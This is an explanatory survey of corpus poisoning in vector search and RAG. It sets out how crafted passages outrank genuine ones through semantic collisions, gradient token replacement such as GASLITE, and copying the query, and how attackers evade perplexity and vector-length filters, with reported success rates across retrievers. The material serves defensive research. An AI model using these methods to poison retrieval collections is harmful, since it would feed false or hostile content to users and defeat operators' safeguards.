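# Crafted documents in vector search: how they outrank genuine ones, and what per-source caps and reranking can and cannot stop

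## How does a vector search decide which documents to return?

Vector search finds documents by meaning. A model turns each text in a collection into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and does the same with the user's query. The system then returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "rail refund" can therefore find a page about getting money back for a train ticket, even if the page contains neither word. Search engines use vector search, and so do chatbots that look things up before they answer.

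Closeness between two lists of numbers doesn't guarantee that a text is true or useful. Anyone who can add a text to the collection can word it, or have a computer optimise it, so that its numbers are close to those of a query they choose. Such a *crafted passage* can push genuine documents out of the results, and planting these passages is called *corpus poisoning*. Operators have two common defences. A *per-source cap* limits the results to a fixed number of passages from any one source, such as a web domain or an uploader. A *reranker* is a second model that reads the query together with each passage, scores the passage's relevance, and reorders the results by score. How well either defence works depends on how the system processes a query.

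### One query, from the collection to the answer

Before a user asks a government help site how long a passport renewal takes, software has already done most of the processing. It has cut every document in the collection into *chunks*, partly because embedding models accept only so much text at once (512 tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, for the widely used model Contriever) and partly because a few sentences on renewal times match the question more closely than a forty-page handbook does. An embedding model has mapped each chunk to one vector, and a searchable index stores the vectors. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, attacked models whose vectors contain 768 to 4,096 numbers.

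When the question arrives, the model embeds it too, and the index returns the nearest chunks. The embedding model and the index together make up the *retriever*. In a simple system, the k nearest chunks, the *top-k*, go straight to the user, with k often five or ten. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline as typical of real deployments. In it, the retriever passes a larger *candidate pool*, for example a hundred chunks, to a reranker, which picks the top-k. A chunk outside the pool never reaches the reranker, however good it is.

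The top-k may then appear on a page of results for a person to read. Or they go to a language model that writes an answer from them, which is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG); the language model in that position is the *reader*. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put standard RAG into two equations:

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}\big), \qquad y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$$

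E is the embedding model; σ is a similarity measure; D₁, D₂ and so on are the documents in the collection 𝒟; F is the reader; P is its instructions; and y is the answer. Neither equation has a term for who wrote a document or whether its content is correct.

Chunking affects attacks because an attacker who tunes a whole document to match a query can't be sure where the system will cut it. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems do not index documents verbatim. Nie and colleagues measured how much similarity was lost on 100 documents per attack. They divided the similarity between the query and a document's best chunk by the similarity between the query and the whole document, so a value of 1 means that cutting did not reduce the similarity. The median for each of three published attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34 with 128-character chunks and around 0.7 with 512-character chunks. A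 128-character chunk holds only about twenty words, and probably few operators use chunks that small, so the lower figures are close to a worst case for the attacker. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed to survive cutting kept a median of 0.81 even with 128-character chunks.

It also matters whether a system cuts a document before or after the model processes it. Most systems cut first and embed each chunk by itself. In *late chunking*, the model processes the whole document before it is cut, so each chunk's vector also reflects some of the surrounding text. In a pipeline with a reranker and 128-character chunks, the cut-resistant attack steered the reader's answer for roughly 80 to 86% of questions under ordinary chunking and 70 to 77% under late chunking. Late chunking made the attack less effective, but not by enough to rely on it as a defense.

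### Dot product and cosine

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same in three. Let the query have the vector (1, 2, 2) and a passage the vector (2, 1, 2). The *dot product* multiplies the numbers position by position and adds up the results:

1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8

*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √(1+4+4) = 3 for both the query and the passage. The cosine is therefore 8 / (3×3) ≈ 0.89. It always falls between −1 and 1, and 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

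Doubling every number in the passage's vector gives (4, 2, 4) and doubles the dot product to 16. The cosine stays at 0.89 because the vector's length doubles too. A passage can therefore gain from having a longer vector in a system that ranks by dot product, while only the vector's direction counts in a system that ranks by cosine. The two measures give the same number if the system first scales all vectors to length 1. Both are in use. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked retrievers that use the dot product in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, the paper that introduced corpus poisoning in its present form. Chang and colleagues worked with the cosine, which they call the most widely used measure.

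Training places texts with similar meanings close together. For several of the retrievers that Zhong and colleagues attacked, developers adjusted the model until a question and a passage that answers it scored higher than a mismatched pair. The score is a learned proxy for relevance. It tends to be good on text like the training text, but these models weren't trained on passages built to exploit the score.

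### Why the passages come first

MS MARCO, a collection of web passages that many of these experiments use, holds 8.8 million passages. Running a neural network over all of them for every query would be far too slow. Vector search avoids this by turning each passage and each query into a vector separately, then comparing the vectors with a dot product or cosine. Because a passage's vector depends only on the passage, the operator can compute it in advance, and only the query needs embedding at query time.

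The drawback of this speed is that the model must compress each passage into a fixed list of numbers without the question as an input, and that single vector has to serve every question anyone might later ask. The retriever never checks the passage's text to see whether it answers the particular question. A reranker does that, if there is one.

Scoring each passage separately also helps an attacker. Someone with a copy of the embedding model can embed a draft passage and an expected query, then compute the exact score the passage will get before adding it to the collection. Adding the passage can shift the ranks of the others but doesn't change their scores. A passage enters the top-k if fewer than k others score higher, so with k = 5, a crafted passage has to outscore the fifth-best genuine one. The genuine passage it displaces stays in the index but is no longer returned for that query.

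### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature can only write to the collection. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists the usual ways to do so: edits to Wikipedia, web pages that a crawler will index, company wikis and shared documentation, and material that an operator imports from third parties. The attacker cannot change the parameters of the embedding model, the reranker or the reader, or the text of the user's query. On this ground, Zhong and colleagues distinguish corpus poisoning from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training examples. In corpus poisoning, the retriever still works as designed.

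Papers differ in what access they assume the attacker has, which matters when comparing their results. Nie and colleagues let the attacker modify existing documents as well as insert new ones. Tran and colleagues regard insert-only access as the realistic case, in which the attacker can't delete genuine documents or read the collection. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, and can only push the crafted passage's score as high as possible.

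The attacker can't change the query, but studies usually assume the attacker knows it. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the attacker the exact target questions. This favours the attacker, since real users phrase the same question in many ways. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter test, with questions that had played no part in optimising their passages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) compares attackers who know more or fewer of the query's terms.

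How much the attacker knows about the embedding model makes the largest practical difference. There are three common levels.

- With *white-box* access the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate, for each word of a draft, which replacement is likely to raise the similarity most. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because many embedding models are free to download. *PRA-RAG* (2026) assumes full knowledge of the retriever together with no knowledge of the reader's parameters.
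- In a *transfer* attack the attacker optimises against a substitute model and hopes that the passage will also score well on the real one. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, optimised passages against Contriever. They reached the top ten for 84.6% of targeted questions when Contriever was also the victim, and for 64.7% on average across five other retrieval models, two of them commercial.
- With *query-only* access the attacker sends texts to a service and sees what comes back. Chang and colleagues needed nothing more than an ordinary programming interface that returns embeddings. Their method makes at most 150,000 calls per targeted query, which cost $0.21 with one of OpenAI's embedding models.

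Papers often use "black-box" for anything short of white-box, so the term covers very different levels of access. In Chang and colleagues' setting, the attacker receives the embeddings themselves. Tran and colleagues' definition allows only queries and the ranked documents that come back, which is much less information. Lu and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but their attacker never queries the victim system. Anyone comparing black-box attacks therefore needs to check what access each one assumes.

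### Two ways to count success

*Hit rate at k* is the share of targeted queries for which at least one crafted passage appears in the top-k. *Attack success rate* is the share of targeted queries for which the reader model gives the attacker's answer. If people read the results themselves, only the hit rate applies, because no model generates an answer. In RAG, a crafted passage that reaches the reader model may not change its answer, so the hit rate can be high while the attack success rate is low.

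Qian's experiments show the gap most directly. They used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, with one crafted passage for each. When the passage was optimised for retrieval but carried no false claim, the hit rate at 10 was 84.6% and the attack success rate was 21.3%. Adding a sentence that stated the false claim left the hit rate at 84.6% but raised the attack success rate to 57.5%. The identical hit rates are odd, because an extra sentence changes a passage's embedding and one would expect the hit rate to move at least a little. The 21.3% is also surprisingly high for passages that do not contain the wrong answers. Qian calls this success incidental, and it suggests that the 57.5% should be compared with a baseline well above zero. The reader was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative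 than the rates themselves, which are a poor guide to how readers in use now would perform.

A hit does not always lead to a wrong answer. The crafted passage may rank too low to reach the reader. Qian's reader received five passages, and the hit rate at 5 was 76.8%, so some of the hits at 10 never reached it. Genuine passages in the same top-k may contradict the crafted one. As Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the hit rate at 10 fell by 12 percentage points and the attack success rate by 18, which is consistent with better genuine evidence diluting the false claim. The reader may also answer from its training instead of the passages. Qian attributes about 18% of the failed attacks to this happening with well-established constants such as the speed of light.

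All five attacks that Lu and colleagues compared on Natural Questions had a hit rate at 5 of 100%, while the attack success rate, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, ranged from 30% to 88%. The hit rate means very little here because the index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages next to 100 crafted ones, and the count included crafted passages written for other questions. Five passages drawn at random from such an index would include a crafted one about 95% of the time. The attack whose passages ranked first least often, 47% of the time, changed the most answers, and the one whose passages ranked first most often, 90% of the time, changed the fewest. Lu and colleagues compared single runs on samples that may differ between attacks, so this is only an association, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rank alone decides the answer.

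Another limitation of hit rate is that it counts a query once, whether crafted passages take one of the five places or all of them. This matters for any rule that limits how many results a source may have. Lu and colleagues therefore also report the average share of the top-k that crafted passages occupy, which was between 45% and 47% for all five attacks on Natural Questions.

The measured attack success rate depends on how the answers are judged. Qian's 57.5% is the share of answers that a language model judged to endorse the false claim. A plain text search for the attacker's answer in the same outputs gave a higher figure, 68.9%, because an answer can mention a claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that the choice of criterion can change which defence performs best. They also found that, with some defences, a system gave the attacker's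 answer to questions where it had not done so without the defence.

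## How can a crafted document outrank the genuine ones?

Researchers often probe language models with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person reads them the same way but the model's output changes. In a typical case from *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed one letter of "mood" in a news item, and a classifier's label switched from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. Such edits hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 87% on the original articles and 86% on the altered ones.

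Crafted passages rely on *semantic collisions*, which Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) named in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. A semantic collision is a text unrelated to the input that a model nonetheless scores as equivalent or relevant to it. This error is the opposite of the one in an adversarial example, where a model gives different outputs for two nearly identical texts.

Song and colleagues barred the search from using the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the input, so the high scores did not come from shared words. Their closest test to vector search used a *bi-encoder*, which embeds a line of dialogue and each of 20 candidate replies separately, then ranks the replies by dot product. Their least restricted collisions ranked first for 99.8% of the dialogues. Outranking 20 candidates is much easier than outranking millions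 of passages, but the collisions also outscored the correct reply, by 23.8 to 17.1 on average. The paper's document-retrieval test targeted a reranker, not a vector index.

There are probably many collisions. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculated in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a 30-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about 10¹³⁵ forms. Nearly all are gibberish unlike anything in the training text, so training has done little to determine where their embeddings lie.

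The attacker doesn't need a near-perfect match either, because a crafted passage only has to be closer to the query than the genuine passages, which are often far from the queries they answer. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the angle between medical questions and the five nearest passages in a collection of textbooks. The average was around 70° for Contriever (a cosine of 0.34). For MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, it was between 41° and 53° (a cosine of 0.75 to 0.60).

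### The best position for one passage and many queries

If an attacker targets a single query, the best vector for the crafted passage is the query's own, which gives a cosine similarity of 1. An attacker who wants to reach everyone asking about mortgages needs a passage that scores well on many queries, most of which the attacker will never see. Zhong and colleagues therefore maximised the average similarity between a passage and a sample of queries. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) showed that this objective reduces to matching a single vector.

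Let q₁ to qₙ be the query vectors and p the passage vector, all scaled to length 1, so that dot product and cosine are the same. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)\cdot p \;=\; m\cdot p$$

where m is the average of the query vectors. The product m·p is largest when p points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m. To find that length, multiply m by itself. This gives n² products of query vectors, divided by n². Of these, n are a query times itself, which is 1, and the other n(n−1) are pairs of different queries, whose average cosine we call r. So

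$$\|m\|^2=\frac{n+n(n-1)r}{n^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}, \qquad \text{best mean cosine}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

Suppose three queries about mortgages have an average cosine of 0.46 with each other. The highest mean cosine a single crafted passage can have with them is √((1 + 2×0.46)/3) = √0.64 = 0.80. If the genuine passages score 0.75, the crafted passage outranks them. If the three queries are instead on unrelated subjects and their average cosine is 0, the highest possible mean is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, and the crafted passage ranks below the genuine ones.

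A crafted passage can outrank genuine ones more easily for queries on one theme than for all queries. Queries on one theme have similar vectors, so their average is long and a passage can be close to all of them at once. The vectors of unrelated queries point in different directions and largely cancel out when averaged, so the average is close to none of them.

A shared theme isn't always enough, though. As the number of queries grows, the best mean cosine falls towards √r. With r = 0.46, it is 0.72 for ten queries and approaches 0.68 as more are added, both below the genuine passages' 0.75. The best mean cosine stays above 0.75 for any number of queries only if r exceeds about 0.56.

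Extra passages help because the attacker can divide the queries into groups and aim one passage at each. Take six queries, three about mortgages and three about golf, with r = 0.46 within each theme and 0 between them. A single passage for all six reaches a mean cosine of 0.57, while two passages, one per theme, reach 0.80 each. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases quickly. Zhong and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On vectors of length 1, it favours groups whose members have high cosines with each other, and therefore a high r. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared it with several alternatives and found that it was usually the best.

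Their experiments fit the geometry. Ten passages aimed at one theme reached the top ten for over half of unseen queries on six of nine models, while a hundred passages aimed at queries of every kind did so for 5 to 20% on most models.

### Where the average misleads

The attacker wants to win as many queries as possible, but Ben-Tov and Sharif optimise average similarity as a stand-in, for two reasons. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know which scores a passage has to beat. The number of queries won also changes in jumps, so a gradient-based search can't optimise it directly. In their tests, average similarity and the share of queries won rose together during the optimisation.

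The passage with the best average similarity to a set of queries doesn't necessarily outrank genuine passages for the most queries. In the example with three unrelated queries, it outranks them for none, while a passage aimed at just one query would rank first for that one. An average can also hide a low score on one query. If the three mortgage queries had pairwise cosines of 0.90, 0.24 and 0.24, r would still be 0.46 and the best mean cosine still 0.80. But the passage would score 0.89 with two of the queries and 0.62 with the third, where it would rank below a genuine passage scoring 0.75.

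The assumption that unrelated texts have a cosine of 0 is also an idealisation. Ben-Tov and Sharif paired search queries with toxic statements chosen without regard to the queries. The mean cosine was 0.02 with the embedding model MiniLM and 0.69 with another, E5. No statement reached the top ten with either model, because E5 also gives genuine passages higher scores. A cosine of 0.80 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what genuine passages score under the same model.

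When a system ranks by dot product, m still gives the best direction for the passage's vector, but the vector's length also affects the score. The passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised against dot-product models had much longer vectors than genuine passages.

### Copying the query into the passage

The easiest way to bring a passage close to a query is to include the query's words. But in a RAG system, a passage containing only the query would rank well and give the language model no information. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) therefore set two conditions for a crafted passage. It must be in the top-k for the target question (the *retrieval condition*), and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is its only context (the *generation condition*).

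One piece of text may not be good at both matching the question and producing the false answer, so the attacker joins two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. The attacker first writes I, which supports the false answer, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker then chooses S so that the whole passage is similar to the question and the reader still gives the false answer. If the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, S is the question itself. With white-box access, the attacker can optimise S against the retriever.

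Zou and colleagues slightly overstate the generation condition when they call both conditions necessary, because several passages that fail it individually might still change the answer together. Meeting the generation condition is not sufficient either, because genuine passages in the same top-k can outweigh a false one that would have worked alone. Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question, which gives the attack some protection against this.

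A crafted passage can rank highly by including a copy of the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif appended the query to one of their toxic statements. With MiniLM, this raised the passage's mean cosine similarity to the query from 0.02 to 0.62 and put it in the top ten for a third of the queries. Across nine models, that share ranged from 31% to 96%. Repeating the query to fill the available space worked less well than including it once.

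Copying queries into a passage works much less well when the attacker targets a whole theme. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled passages with sample queries on the same subject, and this failed on every model except Contriever. The likely reason is that the embedding of a list of queries isn't the average of their embeddings, which is the vector the attacker needs to match.

### Why an appended message does so little harm

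One might expect a query followed by an unrelated message to land halfway between the two. Xian and colleagues found that the message costs less similarity than that, and they explain it by a property that they call *orthogonal augmentation*. Let f(q) be the embedding of the query and f([q ⊕ p]) the embedding of the query with a text p appended. If f(q) and f(p) are nearly perpendicular, then

$$f([q\oplus p]) \approx f(q)+v, \qquad f(q)\cdot v\approx 0$$

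The appended text moves the document's vector at right angles to the query's vector. Their dot product therefore stays close to f(q)·f(q), the query's dot product with itself. Genuine passages score far lower. With Contriever, the dot product between a question and its five nearest textbook passages averaged 15 to 28% of the question's dot product with itself, depending on the question set.

To check the property, Xian and colleagues appended three sets of texts to medical exam questions. With Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and appending the texts changed it by 0.05 to 0.13, or less than 5%. With MedCPT, the change was below 2%. The property has been observed but not proven, and the test did not always meet the condition that the texts start out perpendicular to the questions. Under MedCPT, even the least similar texts had a dot product of 62.5 with the questions,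 compared with 88.8 for the questions with themselves, so they can hardly have been perpendicular. The small change may therefore have a more general cause than the one Xian and colleagues propose.

The argument is also weaker for systems that rank by cosine. A sideways shift makes the vector longer, which lowers the cosine:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|f(q)\|}{\sqrt{\|f(q)\|^2+\|v\|^2}}$$

If v is as long as f(q), the combined text lies at 45° to the query, a cosine of 0.71. If v is twice as long, the angle is 63° and the cosine 0.45. Both texts would rank above genuine passages at 70°, the average for Contriever. MedCPT's genuine passages lie at 41° to 53°, so the text at 63° would rank below them, while the text at 45° could rank above or below them. The attack works best when the message shifts the vector little and the genuine passages match the query poorly.

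Xian and colleagues tried this on 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, question set and planted message. The messages included invented personal data and passages written to answer different questions. Depending on the combination, the planted text was among the top two results for 58 to 100% of the questions. The researchers suspect that longer questions work better because the message makes up a smaller part of the text.

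The method doesn't depend heavily on exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions and the planted texts kept the original wording, the rate was still around 80% in most cases. But the question and the message must stay in the same chunk. If the system splits them, the chunk that matches the query won't contain the message.

### Replacing words by gradient

An attacker can get closer to the target vector, whether that is one query or the average of many, by searching for new words instead of copying ones they already have. This search is difficult because text is discrete, so the attacker can't make a word slightly more similar to a query, only replace it with another word. Testing every possible one-token replacement in a 30-token passage would take 30 × 32,500 = 975,000 runs of the embedding model just to choose the first change.

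Ebrahimi and colleagues had solved this problem for classifiers. Inside the model, each token has a vector e of its own. The *gradient* of the similarity with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small change would raise the similarity fastest. The effect of replacing one token with another is then roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{sim}\;\approx\;(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e_{\text{old}}}\mathrm{sim}$$

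One forward and one backward pass through the model provide this estimate for every replacement at every position. The original method estimated which edit would most increase a classifier's error. Zhong and colleagues used the same estimate to raise a passage's average similarity to a set of queries. Their method starts from an ordinary passage and repeatedly picks a random position, then uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. It computes the exact similarity for each and keeps the best one if it is an improvement.

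The exact computation is needed because the gradient poorly predicts what replacing a single word will do. It describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. When Su and colleagues compared the gradient's estimates with the true effects, the estimates ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Picking positions at random is also inefficient, because the search can return to a position where it has already failed. Su and colleagues instead spread the shortlist over all positions and try the next-best candidates when none of the first ones helps.

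Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE method first computes the average vector m of the sample queries. It leaves the attacker's message unchanged at the start of the passage and optimises only the string of tokens after it, called the *trigger*. In each round, it averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the trigger, so that the estimate depends less on the exact wording. It then replaces tokens at several positions, one at a time, keeping the replacement at each position that brings the passage's vector closest to m.

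The method also rejects any trigger whose tokens would change if it were written out as text and split into tokens again. Different sequences of tokens can produce the same text, so a retriever may get different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised, which lowers the score. Ben-Tov and Sharif see this as the main reason why Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse in their tests than copying the query. An attacker can submit only text, so a result measured on the optimised tokens overstates the threat.

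For single queries, GASLITE's passages reached mean cosines between 0.83 and 0.97 on the five models that rank by cosine, even though each passage opened with an unrelated toxic statement. For themes, Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated a perfect attack by using the average query vectors in place of passages. GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every model. So with this objective, the spread of the queries limits the attacker more than the difficulty of finding the right words does.

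In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) target a genuine document's position in embedding space and use no queries. They train one model to turn a retriever's token-level vectors back into text. For each target document, they then train a small network to alter those vectors so that the decoded words differ as much as possible while the document's overall embedding barely moves. Because the crafted text's embedding is close to the target's, it should rank about where the target ranks. The attacker does not have to guess what users will ask, but does need to read documents in the collection, which GASLITE does not require.

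### Fluent text and the perplexity filter

Text optimised for similarity alone usually looks like a string of random words, so an operator can try to filter it out by dropping every passage whose *perplexity* is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random words have a higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

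An attacker who expects the filter can include fluency in the objective. Song and colleagues maximise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot S(x,c)+\beta\cdot\log P(c)$$

where S(x, c) is the similarity between the query x and the collision c, P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to the collision, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of fluency. With β = 0, any word that raises the similarity will do. With a larger β, the search prefers words that also fit what comes before them. One version of their method writes the passage from left to right, as a language model would, and picks each word from the likely continuations according to both criteria.

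Requiring fluent text somewhat lowers the similarity an attacker can achieve, because it rules out most of the 10¹³⁵ possible texts. In the dialogue test, the share of collisions ranked first fell from 99.8% to 86.0%. The drop was larger in the test against a reranker, where the share of irrelevant news articles lifted into the top ten fell from 50% to 12%. Song and colleagues suggest that short, narrow search topics make fluent collisions harder to find.

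The perplexity filter is much less useful against collisions made with a fluency term, because their perplexity overlaps with that of genuine text and no threshold separates the two. Song and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of the collisions and measured how much genuine text it also removed. For collisions made without a fluency term, the filter removed between 0 and 5% of genuine text across five datasets. For the fluent ones, it removed 14% of the text in the news-article collection, 21% of Quora questions, 60% of the text in a news-summary dataset and about 94% of dialogue lines. Even a 14% loss would remove about 1.2 million passages from a collection the size of MS MARCO.

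The attacker doesn't need the operator's language model to evade a perplexity filter. Song and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, but when they attacked models based on BERT, they optimised fluency with a different language model, also built from BERT. On a paraphrase dataset attacked this way, a filter that caught 90% of the fluent collisions would also have discarded 95% of the genuine text.

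A text can have low perplexity and still be unreadable. Language models assign high probability to endless repetition of common words, so one of Song and colleagues' variants fills part of the collision with such words. A person would spot the result at once, but it passes the perplexity filter far more often than ordinary gibberish does.

Ben-Tov and Sharif set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among genuine passages, so that it removed none of them. The filter worked against ordinary GASLITE passages. They then tried adding a perplexity term to the objective, allowing only tokens that GPT-2 rated as likely, and cutting the trigger from 100 tokens to 10. All three adaptive attacks kept most of their success after filtering. The short trigger probably works because perplexity is an average over the whole passage, so ten odd tokens after a fluent message raise it only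 a little.

Some attacks don't need a fluency term. The simpler form of PoisonedRAG uses a question followed by a few plausible sentences, which is already ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues found perplexity-based detection insufficient against their attack. Li and colleagues also report much lower perplexity for their passages than for those made by word replacement, because the model that generates them was trained on genuine documents.

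## How easily are current embedding models fooled?

Zhong and colleagues made the first broad measurements in 2023. They optimised 50-token passages on the training questions of Natural Questions, added them to its collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and measured the hit rate at 20 on unseen test questions. A single passage reached 84% against Contriever but had almost no effect on the other four models. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the hit rate was at least 50% on every model.

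The crafted passages worked much better on other collections than on other models. Fifty passages optimised against Contriever on Natural Questions had a top-20 hit rate of 94% on a collection of financial questions and 70% on a collection of debate arguments. When Zhong and colleagues moved passages from Contriever to Contriever-ms, a version with further training on MS MARCO, the hit rate was below 0.5%. It was zero against BM25, a ranking method that matches keywords and uses no embeddings.

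### What a repeat of the experiment changed

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows the hit rate at 20 on Natural Questions, in percent, with the original result before the slash and the rerun result after it. DPR and ANCE are retrievers trained on questions paired with relevant passages.

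| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

Most of the results hold up, but those for Contriever-ms do not. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original paper, but a single typo can't fully explain the difference, because the repeat gave higher figures for this model in all six conditions, including 95% instead of 35% with 50 passages on MS MARCO. The original figures suggested that further training had almost eliminated Contriever's weakness to a single passage, while the corrected ones suggest that it only reduced it.

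Li and colleagues also cut the time to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by optimising against the average query vector, as GASLITE does. When they tested passages crafted for each of seven retrievers on the other six, most hit rates were 0%, which confirms that this attack hardly transfers.

In a further test, the attacker had no sample queries and aimed the passages at clusters of the collection's own texts. On two small collections, crafted passages amounting to 0.01% of the texts (about one passage in a collection of 8,674) still reached the top 20 results for more than 80% of queries against both Contriever models. The attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a more recent retriever.

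### Nine models under a stronger attack

An attack can have a low hit rate because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. To tell these apart, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the GASLITE attack with white-box access against nine models on MS MARCO. For comparison, they also inserted the attacker's message alone, the message followed by sample queries, and passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method.

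When the attacker knew the exact query, a single GASLITE passage ranked first for every query tested on all nine models. The test used only about 50 queries, but the older method got a passage into the top 10 results for just 27% to 100% of those same queries, depending on the model. Some of the apparent robustness in earlier work therefore came from the weakness of the attack.

Ben-Tov and Sharif say a more realistic attacker knows only the theme of the queries. They picked eight themes from MS MARCO's queries, including mortgages, vaccines and Boston, gave the attacker half of the queries on each, and tested on the other half. With ten crafted passages, at least one reached the top ten for most unseen queries on six of the nine models. On Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen query. With ten passages, at least one reached the top 100 for close to 100% of unseen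 queries on every model. This last figure may matter more for a system with a reranker, since a pool of 100 candidates would nearly always include a crafted passage, even where the retriever alone would seldom place one in the top ten.

An attacker who wanted to reach queries on any subject did much worse, as the previous section showed with its figure of 5 to 20% for a hundred passages. Even with 25,000 sample queries, a single passage had a hit rate at 10 of zero. Zhong and colleagues' method stayed below 6%, and the message, alone or with sample queries, never appeared even in the top hundred.

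Newer architectures made little difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three more recent models, two of them built on large language models, and their crafted documents again reached the top ten for every known query. When the attacks targeted a theme instead, two of the three models were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and the largest, Stella (1.5 billion parameters), was slightly more resistant.

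Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether their passages would work outside the benchmark by putting ten from the Harry Potter theme, unchanged, into OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers from uploaded documents. The collection was the seven novels, which the application split into chunks using its own method. A crafted passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers were negative about the character, as the attacker intended. With the unoptimised message, the figures were 5% and 0%.

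The study also tested a defence that removes any passage whose vector is longer than that of every genuine passage. Against Contriever-ms, this filter caught the ordinary GASLITE passages. An adaptive version of the attack that penalised long vectors got through, but its hit rate at 10 on themes was only 9.6%, which is low for one of the most vulnerable models in the study. The length filter was much harder to evade than the perplexity filter, but it is useful only in systems that rank by dot product.

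### Why Contriever is a poor yardstick

Contriever's weakness has at least two plausible causes. One is that it ranks relevant genuine passages poorly, so crafted ones can outrank them more easily. Unlike the other eight models, it was not trained on MS MARCO. On that dataset it scores 21% on nDCG at 10, a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 37 to 42% for the others.

The other is vector length. Li and colleagues found that the vectors of their crafted passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine passages in the same collection. At the same angle to the query, a crafted passage would have about five times the dot product. If the genuine passages lie at 70° to the query, a cosine of 0.34, as they did on average for the medical questions in the previous section, a crafted passage would match their score at a cosine of 0.34 × 1.69 / 8.51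 ≈ 0.07. That is an angle of 86°, nearly perpendicular to the query. For Dragon+, the crafted vectors were only 8% longer than the genuine ones.

Many earlier studies relied on Contriever, including Zhong and colleagues' and PoisonedRAG. Where these studies found high hit rates on unseen queries with one or a few passages, the results probably don't carry over to other models, as the table above suggests. Hit rates for exact, known queries are more likely to carry over, because GASLITE reached 100% on all nine models. Low hit rates on models other than Contriever may make those models look safer than they are, since a better attack could have raised the rates.

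### Dot product and narrow embedding spaces

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models that rank by dot product tended to be easier to attack than models that rank by cosine. Among the dot-product models, attacks succeeded more often where the crafted vectors were longer.

But dot product scoring can't fully explain why some models are easier to fool than others. All seven retrievers in Li and colleagues' study use it, yet DPR and Dragon+ are far more robust than Contriever. Vulnerability may depend on whether an attacker can find text that produces a long vector, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why this is easy in some models and hard in others.

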